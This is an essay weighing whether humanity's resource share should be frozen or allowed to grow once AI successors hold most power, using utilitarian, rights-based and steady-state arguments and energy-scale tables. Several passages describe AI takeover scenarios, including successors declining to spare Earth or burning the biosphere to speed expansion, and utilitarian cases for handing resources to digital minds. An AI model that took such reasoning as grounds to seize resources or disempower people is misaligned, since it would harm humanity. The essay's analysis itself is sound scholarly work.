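# Should humanity's share be frozen or left to grow in a world led by AI?

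## What it would mean to freeze the human share

Some forecasters expect AI systems to surpass humans in ability within decades and eventually hold most of the world's power and resources. Writers in philosophy, economics and AI policy disagree about how much of the world humanity should keep if it survives alongside them. On one view, humans would have a claim to a secure existence at roughly today's scale. On another, they could also claim rising living standards, the freedom to enhance their bodies and minds, a science of their own and a chance to settle space.

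Here, "successors" are AI systems, possibly conscious, that hold most power and resources after humans cease to lead but live on. The "human share" is the matter, energy and territory that humans and their descendants may use. Some people use "successor" in a darker sense, in which humans die out. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that machines could carry a human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans die.

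Suppose the successors offer to let humans keep the Earth, safe from attack, and consume as much as they do today forever. In return, humans would give up any claim to other planets and stars, and would never become richer than they are now. Most people's lives would go on much as before. But a farmer in a poor country might object that the offer fixes her consumption far below that of a banker in Zurich, and ends the growth that might have let her grandchildren catch up.

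The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a more generous version of this offer as a likely outcome of present AI development. In that version, AIs with at least a slight regard for human welfare leave humanity a tiny share of the available resources, and people live as well as that share allows. The offer above limits what people may consume as well as what they may own.

### The four goods in dispute

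Under the offer, the successors would withhold rising living standards, enhancement, science and expansion from humanity. They could grant any of these alone, though people tend to discuss them together as progress.

Living standards could rise a long way even if people kept their present bodies, did no research and never left Earth. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lists perfect health and physical riches among the things that advanced AI could give humans, and successors could supply both under those limits. The same list includes extreme longevity and cognitive enhancement, which are harder to classify because people could disagree about whether, for example, a drug that lets someone live to 300 is medicine or enhancement.

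Human enhancement does not depend on higher consumption. A person with a better memory need not eat more or own a bigger house. Humans could also choose their own scientific questions and run their own laboratories while their incomes stayed flat, although large experiments would compete with other uses of a limited budget. Alternatively, the successors could hand over finished results, leaving humans with the benefits of science but no part in doing it.

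Expansion is the hardest of the four to grant without the others. People with ordinary bodies and incomes could in principle found towns on Mars, but over longer distances their bodies become an obstacle. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that a craft travelling between groups of galaxies would have to survive for millions of years, and that such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. A right to settle distant galaxies might therefore be of little use to people who are not allowed to alter themselves.

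An offer can include or withhold each of four goods, so it can take sixteen forms. Someone who rejects the opening offer may want only one change to it.

### Three kinds of settlement

A settlement also needs a rule for what happens to the human share, H, as the total resources in use, T, grow. Three rules cover most proposals.

- A fixed amount: H stays at its starting value whatever happens to T. A static reserve, meaning a human share fixed for good at about its present scale, follows this rule.
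- A fixed fraction: H = f × T, where f never changes. The human share grows and shrinks with the whole.
- A claim that rises with human needs or abilities: H = N × c, where N is the number of people and c is what each of them needs, or is able to use, by some agreed standard.

Suppose T is 1,000 units on the day of signing and humans hold 10 of them, or 1%. T then grows a thousandfold, to 1,000,000 units.

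| Rule | Human share after the growth | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 10 | 0.001% |
| Fixed fraction of 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| Needs, if they do not change | 10 | 0.001% |
| Needs, if they rise 50-fold | 500 | 0.05% |
| Needs, if they rise 100,000-fold | 1,000,000 | 100% |

All three rules give humans the same 10 units on the day of signing, so a negotiator who looks only at the first year has no reason to prefer one to another. Once the total has grown a thousandfold, the fixed fraction gives humans a thousand times as much as the fixed amount does. If the human population doubles under the fixed amount, each person gets half as much.

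The needs-based rule can produce any of the results in the table. Its weakness is the bottom row, because people who exist as computer emulations of their brains (uploads) could copy themselves quickly, and every copy would have needs. Bostrom and Shulman see the same problem with digital minds in general, and say a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction in the short run. A claim based on needs or abilities therefore requires a rule about who may create new claimants.

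Existing proposals differ along these lines. Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for humanity, and find the case for each weaker than for the one before. The first is that everybody should have access to a fantastically good life, with the option of "posthuman" development, which is closest to a claim based on needs and abilities. The second is that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. Ord estimates that the region we could affect contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so each person's share would be between a million and a hundred million stars. The third is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources, for example 10%.

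Much depends on what total the fraction is taken from. Bostrom and Shulman take theirs from everything that anyone could ever reach, most of which nobody will use for a very long time. A scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrates how differently a share of current production behaves. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the scenario's "citizen's dividend", a payment to every person that governments tie to the production of computing power. It starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. If the lawmakers in the story had fixed the payment at its first value, each person would receive less than 2% of the linked payment by 2035. The figures are invented, but they show how soon the choice between a fixed payment and one linked to growth could matter if growth were that fast.

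### Freezing resources is not freezing development

The opening offer contains two limits. "You keep the Earth" limits resources, while "You consume what you consume today" limits development, because it forbids people to live better even if they find a way to do so with the resources they have. A new cancer treatment would break the second limit but not the first. Successors could enforce a resource limit by metering energy and watching the borders, but to enforce a limit on development they would have to supervise hospitals, workshops and universities.

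Humans could get more useful energy from a constant energy budget. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, report that about two-thirds of the world's primary energy, the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion, is wasted. In transport, of 105 units that go in, about 20 end up moving people and goods. Eliminating the entire two-thirds loss would triple the useful energy from the same supply. Humans cannot eliminate all of it, but electric motors and heat pumps already recover a good part.

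History is only partly reassuring. The Statistical Review of World Energy reached its 75th edition in June 2026, according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). Since the first edition, energy use has risen sixfold, the world economy fourteenfold and average life expectancy by roughly 50%, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, which draws on the Review. Each unit of energy therefore supports about 2.3 times as much output as it did then (fourteen divided by six). People did learn to do more with less, but using more energy was the larger factor in the growth. The world economy has never run for decades on a flat energy supply, so there is no direct evidence of how that would affect living standards.

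Knowledge is the more promising route, because a proof or a vaccine formula takes very little energy to copy. Other goods may require more resources. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay replying to the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that people soon gain little from additional luxury, but that how long a person can live in the very long run rises almost in proportion to the resources that person controls. If that is right, a fixed reserve could allow great comfort but still limit how long its inhabitants live.

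### The ladder of scale

Five rates of energy use, in watts, help to show what a settlement gives and withholds. Each is far larger than the one before.

| Level | Power | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use in 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ W | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | about 9,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 2 × 10¹³ |
| A large galaxy | about 10³⁷ W | 5 × 10²³ |
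| Starlight of the reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ W | 2 × 10³³ |

The first figure is based on the world energy supply for 2025, which Evans and Nam put at just over 600 exajoules. That averages 1.9 × 10¹³ W over the year, or about 2,300 watts per person. Ord's older figure is lower, at 1.2 × 10¹³ W. The second figure is the power of the sunlight the Earth intercepts, before clouds and ice reflect any of it. Ord rounds it up to 2 × 10¹⁷ W.

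The upper levels are less certain. Ord puts the Milky Way at 4 × 10³⁷ W, the same order of magnitude as the table's figure. He calculates that 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion, could still be reached from Earth despite cosmic expansion. Their combined light equals only about a billion Milky Ways, since the average galaxy is much fainter than ours. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses an earlier estimate of 4 billion galaxies. *A Map of the Universe* finds that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which lies within Ord's range. Roughly 10¹⁰ galaxies is a reasonable working figure, but it assumes travel at close to the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, only a thousandth as much matter would be within reach.

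The ladder shows that the opening offer is ambiguous, since it could fix either human territory or human energy use. Humans would have far more room to grow under a fixed territory, because Earth receives about 9,000 times as much energy as they now use. Their energy use could grow a thousandfold and still equal only about a ninth of the sunlight that reaches the planet, although waste heat may prevent growth on that scale. The choice makes little difference to the successors, because all the sunlight that reaches Earth is about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

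### Why the question arises now

The expectation that AI will predominate rests partly on the advantages software has over humans. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* lists faster thinking, the ability to pool what many copies have learned, and the ease of copying a mind. AI systems would have these advantages even if none were much smarter than the smartest human.

Forecasters with a good recent record also take the prospect seriously. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project correctly predicted the rapid rise of coding agents (AI systems that write software with little supervision) in early 2026. Its new scenario is a plan for how things could go well, and even there humans give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, while elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans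 and AI*, published in November 2026, presents a less encouraging economic model of what happens to the human population as AI becomes more abundant. In it, natural selection favours some alignment with humans, but not necessarily enough to sustain them. A scenario and a model cannot establish that humans will lose the lead, but they are a reason to work out the terms while humans still have bargaining power.

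There are serious arguments for four positions on those terms. The first favours a static reserve because the successors could do more good with everything else, especially if some of them are super-beneficiaries, beings far more efficient than humans at turning resources into well-being. The second is that humans would lose little by accepting a limit, since a society can be good without growing. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws on related ideas when it recommends aiming for enough instead of the maximum, though it mainly seeks to restrain the growth of AI. The third favours open-ended development, with rising living standards, enhancement, science and expansion and no ceiling set in advance. Its defenders regard a permanent ceiling as permanent disempowerment, because humans would survive with no prospect of ever matching the successors. The fourth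 is that nobody should decide yet. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open, and *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light-years around Earth now and leaving each shell beyond that to a later process.

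## The case for a fixed reserve from the successors' opportunity cost

The main argument for a fixed reserve is based on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. The successors cannot use energy that humans use, and they may be able to do much more good with it. Suppose a town has enough spare electricity either to heat its outdoor pool through the winter or to run a thousand digital minds that would otherwise stay switched off. If each of those minds would enjoy the winter as much as a person does, heating the pool looks hard to justify. On this argument, the same reasoning applies to everything humans might gain from letting their share grow.

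Shulman and Bostrom (2020) supply most of this argument's premises in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, although they do not recommend a freeze. They list nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, which are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being.

### How digital minds could gain more from the same resources

The simplest routes need no new kind of experience. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, so a digital population with enough hardware could grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries. Digital minds would also need fewer resources, since they do not eat, need housing or fall ill. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life from the same energy. Humans now use an average of 2,300 watts each, so a digital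 mind would have to run on about 19 watts to reach that ratio. A human brain uses roughly that much, so the figure is physically possible, but nobody has built such a mind.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for the consultancy Arb Research, objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence for these low running costs. It also points out that digital minds could be numerous without being efficient. A billion of them would have a billion claims, but if each needed as much energy as a human, they would produce no more well-being from that energy than humans would.

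Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Running a mind faster takes more hardware, roughly in proportion at first, so speed adds little well-being per unit of energy. But it lets a single mind keep benefiting from extra resources long after a human would have run out of uses for them.

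Successors might also have better experiences than humans do. Humans evolved to feel pleasure in small doses, which boredom and satiety soon cut short. Engineers could remove those limits, and they might build minds that feel stronger pleasures than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that there was more selection pressure for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can gain it nearly as much. Engineers would not have to reproduce that imbalance in the minds they design.

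The Arb Research commentary questions this, because the strongest possible pleasure may be equally intense in every conscious mind. One reader replied with a thought experiment in which a human brain is copied into a computer and then changed repeatedly, with each change strengthening its experiences. The final mind would feel more than the original person did, though perhaps nobody could say how much more.

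If well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers could produce it by creating minds whose wants are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would refuse to count such a wish, but designers could also give a mind wants that most people respect, such as wants for love and achievement, in versions that take few resources to satisfy in a virtual world. Unusually strong wants are harder to make sense of. In standard decision theory, if a function u describes someone's preferences, then so does a × u + b for any positive a. We can therefore infer from a person's choices how they rank their own options, but not that their desire is a thousand times stronger than somebody else's.

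Theories that list objective goods, such as knowledge, friendship and virtue, allow superhuman amounts of each, though a life devoted to one of them might lack the balance that some of these theories require. The size of a mind may also matter. If well-being rises more slowly with size than the resources needed to build the mind, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it rises faster, a few giant ones. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

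The argument has force if any one of these routes works, and some would also be open to enhanced or uploaded humans. All of them assume that digital minds have moral status.

### From greater efficiency to a human share of zero

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it. Let h be the fraction of all resources that humans hold, and let a and b be the well-being that humans and successors respectively get from each unit. Total well-being from T units is then:

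W = T × [a × h + b × (1 − h)]

If b is greater than a, W rises whenever h falls and is highest when h is zero. Successors would have the same claim to everything whether they were 1% or a million times more efficient than humans. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that humans should hand over all resources, and perish if they are no longer useful. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism with a similar case, a "utility monster" that gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose.

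The formula implies that the reserve should be zero, so a static reserve, which keeps today's scale, needs a further premise. The most plausible one is a right to keep what one already has. Humans live on the Earth and use it, but nobody owns the distant galaxies. A defender of the freeze can therefore say that rights protect the existing human share, and that everything unowned should go to whoever would do the most good with it. Humans would lose nothing they have now, and an enormous number of other beings would gain good lives. Nobody has to die under this version of the argument, which makes it much easier to accept than plain utilitarianism.

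### What experts expect of digital minds

It is uncertain whether such successors will exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% probability that one would exist by 2030, and a 50% probability that one would exist by 2050. The median estimate was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

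Respondents were much more doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was zero. Some respondents thought engineers could not build such minds so soon, or that no company would have a reason to. Others suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, or that "1,000 times human welfare" has no clear meaning. Those who took the idea seriously noted that utilitarians might create such minds on purpose, and that even a few of them could account for most of the welfare in existence.

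The doubts weaken the argument for a reserve only a little. Caviola and Saad asked about the capacity of individuals, while the argument depends on well-being per unit of resources. A billion ordinary digital minds that each use a hundredth of the resources a human does would be enough to support it, although none would pass the survey's threshold. Ten years is also short compared with a settlement meant to last forever.

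A fifth of the survey's respondents, however, expected digital welfare to be negative on balance. If the successors mostly suffered, giving them more resources could increase suffering, and the total view would then favour keeping resources away from them. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey's sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

### The 99.99% compromise

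Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human perspective it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. They do not show how they arrive at the 90% figure, as Arb Research complains in its commentary.

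Suppose every tenfold increase in resources does humans the same amount of good, so that value rises with the logarithm of resources. Let G be the number of tenfold increases between what humans use today and everything within reach. With a 0.01% share, or one ten-thousandth of the total, humans would get four fewer tenfold increases than if they took everything, so they would keep (G − 4)/G of the possible gain.

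The starlight of the reachable universe is about 2 × 10³³ times present human energy use, so G is about 33.3, and humans would keep 88% of the gain. To reach 90%, G would have to be 40. But Ord notes that stars radiate away less than 0.1% of their mass, while matter falling into a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light. Using black holes could add about two steps to G and raise the share of the gain that humans keep to 89%. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is therefore slightly high on this model.

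If humans were frozen at their present scale, they would gain no steps and so keep 0% of the gain. Under the split, they would have about two million galaxies. If their number stayed the same, each person would command more power than a million Suns produce. The compromise gives humans a fixed fraction of a growing total, so anyone who finds it reasonable has a reason to reject a static reserve.

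But a 0.01% share is generous only if the successors expand beyond Earth. If nobody left and the total were the sunlight that reaches the planet, 0.01% would be 1.7 × 10¹³ watts, slightly less than humans already use. If the total were the Sun's whole output, G would be 13.3 and humans would keep 70% of the gain.

The logarithm is an assumption as well. People with satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can nearly satisfy, would lose even less than the model implies, but others could lose far more. The Arb Research commentary notes that Bostrom had earlier raised the possibility of new, resource-intensive ways to give humans very high well-being. If what people wanted most, such as a longer life, rose in direct proportion to resources, 0.01% of the resources would be worth only 0.01% as much to them as the whole.

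### What each human share would cost the successors

The table compares the successors' loss with the benefit to humans. The successors' values are assumed to be linear, so losing a given fraction of the reachable starlight reduces what they could achieve by the same fraction. The last column uses the logarithmic model.

| Human share | Power | Fraction the successors give up | Part of the possible human gain |
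|---|---|---|---|
| Present energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0% |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 12% |
| One solar system | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 10⁻²⁰ | 40% |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 10⁻⁹ | 73% |
| 0.01% of the reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴² W | 10⁻⁴ | 88% |

Expanding humanity's share from today's scale to a whole solar system would take one part in a hundred billion billion of the successors' resources and give humans 40% of everything they could gain. After that, each additional 3% for humans would take ten times as much as the one before. At some point that becomes too much for the successors to give up, so the argument supports a cap, but it gives no reason to set the cap at today's scale, where the next steps would take almost nothing from them.

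The think tank Forethought reaches a similar view. Its paper *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a future in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, total utilitarians take all the other galaxies, and both groups get nearly the best future they could have. Another Forethought paper, *Better Futures*, estimates that on a linear view an ideal society across the Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of what is feasible, so a total utilitarian would lose only about that fraction by leaving the Milky Way to somebody else. (The estimate counts galaxies, while the table counts starlight, and the Milky Way is brighter than average.)

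A strict supporter of the total view will answer that a small fraction can still be a large absolute loss. The Sun's output could run 4 × 10²⁴ minds at 100 watts each, and their lives would matter however many others there were elsewhere. This is fair, but it applies to the present human share too. The energy that humans use today could run 200 billion such minds, about 24 times the number of people alive.

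The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* calculates that 800 gigawatts, about 4% of present human energy use, would power every living human body. Someone who would refuse humans a solar system because of the minds it could support should also want to cut human energy use most of the way to that level, if not to zero. Only humans' right to keep what they already have justifies stopping at today's level, so opportunity cost plays no part in setting the reserve at that size.

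Opportunity cost could favour a limit near the present scale in two situations. The first is an early shortage. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about the Sun as raw material for computers, notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Until the successors reach other stars, they have only one solar system, and giving it to humans would leave them with almost nothing. *But why would the AI kill us* adds that burning the biosphere for energy could speed up the successors' expansion and let them reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. While most industry was still on Earth, the successors might also badly need the sunlight that a growing humanity would use.

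The shortage would pass. Once the successors were collecting the Sun's whole output, sparing the Earth's sunlight would reduce their energy supply by a fraction of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, according to MIRI's calculation. A task that needed a century of the Sun's output would take less than two seconds longer. An early bottleneck could therefore justify a temporary limit on human growth, perhaps with a larger share promised for later, but not a permanent one.

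In the other situation, the successors' values are strictly linear and they accept no compromise. Forethought doubts that two groups with linear values would gain much from trading with each other, because each would want the same resources for a different purpose. MIRI's essay compares sparing the Earth's sunlight to Bernard Arnault giving a stranger $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but has no reason to do. This is a prediction about how successors would behave and leaves open how they ought to behave. But it means that humans cannot rely on their small use of resources to protect them, even at today's scale.

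Linear values do not always rule out a bargain. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that rivals with different values can each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose humans have a 1% chance of keeping control of all resources, and the successors have a 99% chance of taking them. If both sides agree to the 99.99% split, the successors' expected share rises from 99% to 99.99%, which is a gain even if their values are perfectly linear. Humans exchange a 1% chance of the full gain for a certain 88% of it. The successors would no longer benefit once the humans' chance fell below 0.01%, so the bargain has to be made before then.

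The successors might also fund human flourishing as a shared good, if many factions among them cared about it a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of people who value their own private projects a thousand times as much as a good that everyone cares about. If a million of them pool their resources to fund the shared good, each gets a million times more of it than they could fund alone, and ends up a thousand times better off by their own standards.

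### Objections to giving resources to whoever gains most

Under many moral theories, people don't have to give up their possessions to whoever would benefit most. Deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, often treat giving away one's own property as generous but optional, and taking someone else's as forbidden. This is a good answer to the demand that humans accept a share of zero.

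Property rights also pose a problem for the freeze, because they normally include some freedom to acquire more. A farmer who owns a field may usually clear unclaimed land next to it, and a rule that let her keep the field but never expand it would need its own justification. The successors could reply that unclaimed land goes to whoever gets there first, and that they are faster. That rule would leave humans with little beyond the Earth, for reasons unrelated to well-being.

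Equality can be used to argue for equal payments or for larger payments to humans. Shulman and Bostrom worry that if a basic income were shared equally with rapidly multiplying digital minds, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. The Arb Research commentary replies that many states already pay more to disabled people because their needs are greater, and few people call this unfair to everyone else. Humans could claim a larger payment for the same reason. Shulman and Bostrom also note that most people accept protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. This reasoning justifies meeting human needs whatever the cost, but it does not obviously justify a share that keeps growing after those needs are met.

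A different objection comes from person-affecting views, which hold that morality is about making people happy and that there is no duty to create more happy people. Most of the minds that would fill the galaxies do not exist yet, so nobody would be wronged if they never did. What humans owe the successors would then depend only on the successors who already exist.

Shulman and Bostrom answer that a strict view of this kind would give people no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. The Arb Research commentary points out that one can reject the strict view and still deny that creating happy people is good. Even on a person-affecting view, successors who already exist count, and they could use vast resources by running faster. Such a view also weakens the case for open-ended development, because most of the humans who would enjoy future growth do not exist yet.

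Some philosophers have looked for a theory of value that resists utility monsters without appealing to rights. The best-known alternatives to the total view do not help. Suppose the successors replace one contented human with several much happier digital minds. Total and average well-being both rise. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, also counts the change as an improvement, and repeating it would eventually leave no humans.

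Group prioritarianism avoids this result by giving extra weight to groups that are worse off. In a simple version, the value of an outcome is the sum of the square roots of each group's total well-being. If the successors are k times as efficient as humans, the best human share is 1/(1 + k). For k = 10,000 that is 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. For k = 1,000,000 it is a millionth, or about 20,000 galaxies. The best share would shrink to today's scale only if the successors were about 2 × 10³³ times as efficient as humans. With logarithms instead of square roots, humans would get half of everything for any k. The theory's weak point is the definition of a group, since both the successors and humans could claim more by dividing themselves into many groups.

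### If the successors may not be conscious

The argument from opportunity cost depends on the successors having lives that can go well or badly. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) treats the moral status of advanced AI as an open question. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) calls digital minds largely hypothetical for now and argues that present AI systems could have moral status only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. Shiller also estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. But the estimate counts systems with outward traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, which a system could have without feeling anything.

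On the total view, doubt about whether the successors are conscious is not enough to justify a human share. If conscious successors would be 1,000 times as efficient as humans, giving them the resources has the higher expected value whenever the probability that they are conscious exceeds one in a thousand. But acting on that calculation stakes almost everything on a guess that they are conscious. If they felt nothing, humans and other animals might be the only beings in the reachable universe whose lives mattered. Under a permanent freeze, humans would be using 5 × 10⁻³⁴ of its starlight and could not claim more after the mistake was discovered. Under the 99.99% split, they would have about 2 × 10²⁹ times as much. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split partly as a hedge against moral error, and a static reserve would be a very poor hedge against this particular error.

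## The case that a stationary human society can still be a good one

In the argument from opportunity cost, a fixed human share is a sacrifice for the successors' benefit, but a limit can also be defended solely by what is good for humans. Several philosophers and economists have held that a society can stop growing and still be a good place to live, perhaps a better one than ours. If they are right, humans in a static reserve would lose little, whatever the successors did with everything else. The three main writers who hold this view, Mill, Rawls and Daly, were not thinking of AI, so how far their arguments apply to it depends on exactly what each of them wanted to hold constant.

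### What Mill would and would not freeze

Early economists mostly dreaded the end of growth. Adam Smith assumed that ordinary people would live in hardship once a country's wealth stopped growing. The philosopher John Stuart Mill replied in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that a stationary state would probably be a considerable improvement on the England of his time, where people spent their lives "trampling, crushing, elbowing" each other to get ahead.

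Mill would hold capital and population constant. Knowledge, morals and social institutions would keep improving, and so would what he called the Art of Living, because people would no longer be absorbed in getting rich. Technology would advance too, but people would use it to work less instead of producing more. If output per hour rose by 2% a year and total output stayed the same, a 40-hour week would fall to 20 hours after 35 years and to about five and a half after a century. The opening offer's limit on consumption is therefore much stricter than anything in Mill.

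Mill also attached conditions. In the best state nobody is poor, and Mill thought that poorer countries still needed to produce more. Richer countries instead needed better distribution, and Mill suggested capping what anyone could inherit at enough for a modest independence. Humanity does not meet the poverty condition today. A reserve fixed at the present scale could meet it only if the people inside redistributed a great deal, and the banker in Zurich would have to consume less so that the farmer could consume more.

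The case for a constant population rests on crowding. Mill valued solitude and wild land, and feared a world in which farmers had ploughed every meadow to feed more people who were no happier. This is a good reason to limit how many people live on Earth, but a weaker reason to limit the total number, since people who settled elsewhere would not crowd anyone on Earth.

### When the duty to save ends

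Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that the duty to leave later generations richer has a limit. He imagines people choosing a rule for saving without knowing which generation they belong to. They would require poor generations to save little and richer ones to save more. Once just institutions were secure and everyone could exercise the basic liberties, the required net saving would fall to zero. Later generations would only have to maintain those institutions and the wealth that supports them. Rawls counts knowledge and culture, as well as factories, as part of that wealth.

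This final stage need not be one of great abundance. Rawls thought that people want meaningful work in free association with others, and that beyond some point wealth is more likely to hinder this than help. Utilitarianism has no such stopping point, so it can require poor generations to make heavy sacrifices whenever the total gains to much richer ones are larger.

If Rawls is right, humans in a static reserve would not be failing their descendants by leaving them no richer. But Rawls adds that a society may go on accumulating for other purposes if its members wish. The end of their duty to save does not give anyone else the right to stop them from saving.

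Rawls later extended the idea to relations between countries. He imagined two just countries with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the richer country to compensate the other, because both peoples had chosen freely and were responsible for their choices.

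If the successors take the place of the industrialising country, the example becomes an argument against giving humans a fixed fraction of a growing total. Humans who chose a quiet life could not complain that the successors grew rich through their own efforts. But the two countries started out equal, and the leisurely one could begin saving again if it became dissatisfied. Humans, by contrast, would be dealing with successors who already held most of the world's power, and in a static reserve they could not change course later.

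### Daly's steady state

The economist Herman Daly turned Mill's idea into a definition. *The Economics of the Steady State* (Daly, 1974) defines a steady-state economy as one that maintains a constant population and a constant stock of goods with as little throughput as possible. Throughput is the flow of energy and materials that an economy takes from nature and eventually returns as waste. *A Steady-State Economy* (Daly, 2008) offers a more practical version, in which throughput stays constant at a sustainable level and the population and the stock of goods adjust to what it can support.

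Daly illustrates the difference with a thousand cars that each last ten years, so 100 must be replaced each year. If engineers make cars that last twenty years, only 50 must be replaced. Under the 1974 definition, people would keep a thousand cars and use half the materials, while under the 2008 definition they could go on building 100 cars a year and end up with two thousand. A reserve with a fixed energy budget resembles the 2008 definition.

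Daly called gains of this kind development, as opposed to growth, and wanted as much of it as possible. But he doubted that it could continue forever, since even information technology has a substantial physical base. A steady state would also need a good deal of government. The 1974 proposal includes auctioned quotas for extracting resources and tradable licences to have children. It also sets a minimum and a maximum income, because a society that does not grow has to deal with poverty by sharing.

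Daly's main reason for the steady state is that the economy is part of a finite Earth and damages the ecosystems it depends on as it expands. This is a reason to limit growth on Earth, but a much weaker reason not to use matter and sunlight elsewhere. Daly also distinguishes absolute wants, such as food, from relative wants, which people satisfy only by being better off than others. Relative wants have no upper limit, and growth cannot satisfy them for everyone, because not everybody can be richer than their neighbours. If most of what rich people want is relative, further growth will do them little good, whether on Earth or elsewhere.

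### Does more income still make people more satisfied?

For a time, the data seemed to support Daly. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026) recount in *Economic development and emotional well-being* that in 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that Americans had become much richer without becoming clearly more satisfied. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth later found no such plateau.

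Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. The data consisted of over 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults, whom smartphone prompts had asked how they felt at that moment. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that average happiness rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with about the same gain in happiness. Happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20%, whose remaining troubles may be ones that money does not cure, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above that point.

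Even the limited plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint paper took its $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, the evidence for levelling off was weak even among unhappy people, and there were few data above $200,000. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025) used algorithms that assume no particular curve, and the results also followed the logarithmic pattern.

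The pattern holds between countries too. Fors Connolly and colleagues compared 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023 and found higher life satisfaction and better everyday moods where output per person was higher. Both also tended to rise and fall with output within a country, though in some countries, including Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, the links were near zero or negative.

The table converts these results to a common scale and extends them to a thousandfold rise in income, which is about ten doublings.

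| Comparison | Gain per doubling, as part of the whole scale | Gain from a thousandfold rise, if the pattern continued |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness, individual Americans | 1.2% | 12% |
| Everyday mood, European countries | 6.1% | 61% |
| Life satisfaction, European countries | 9.3% | 93% |

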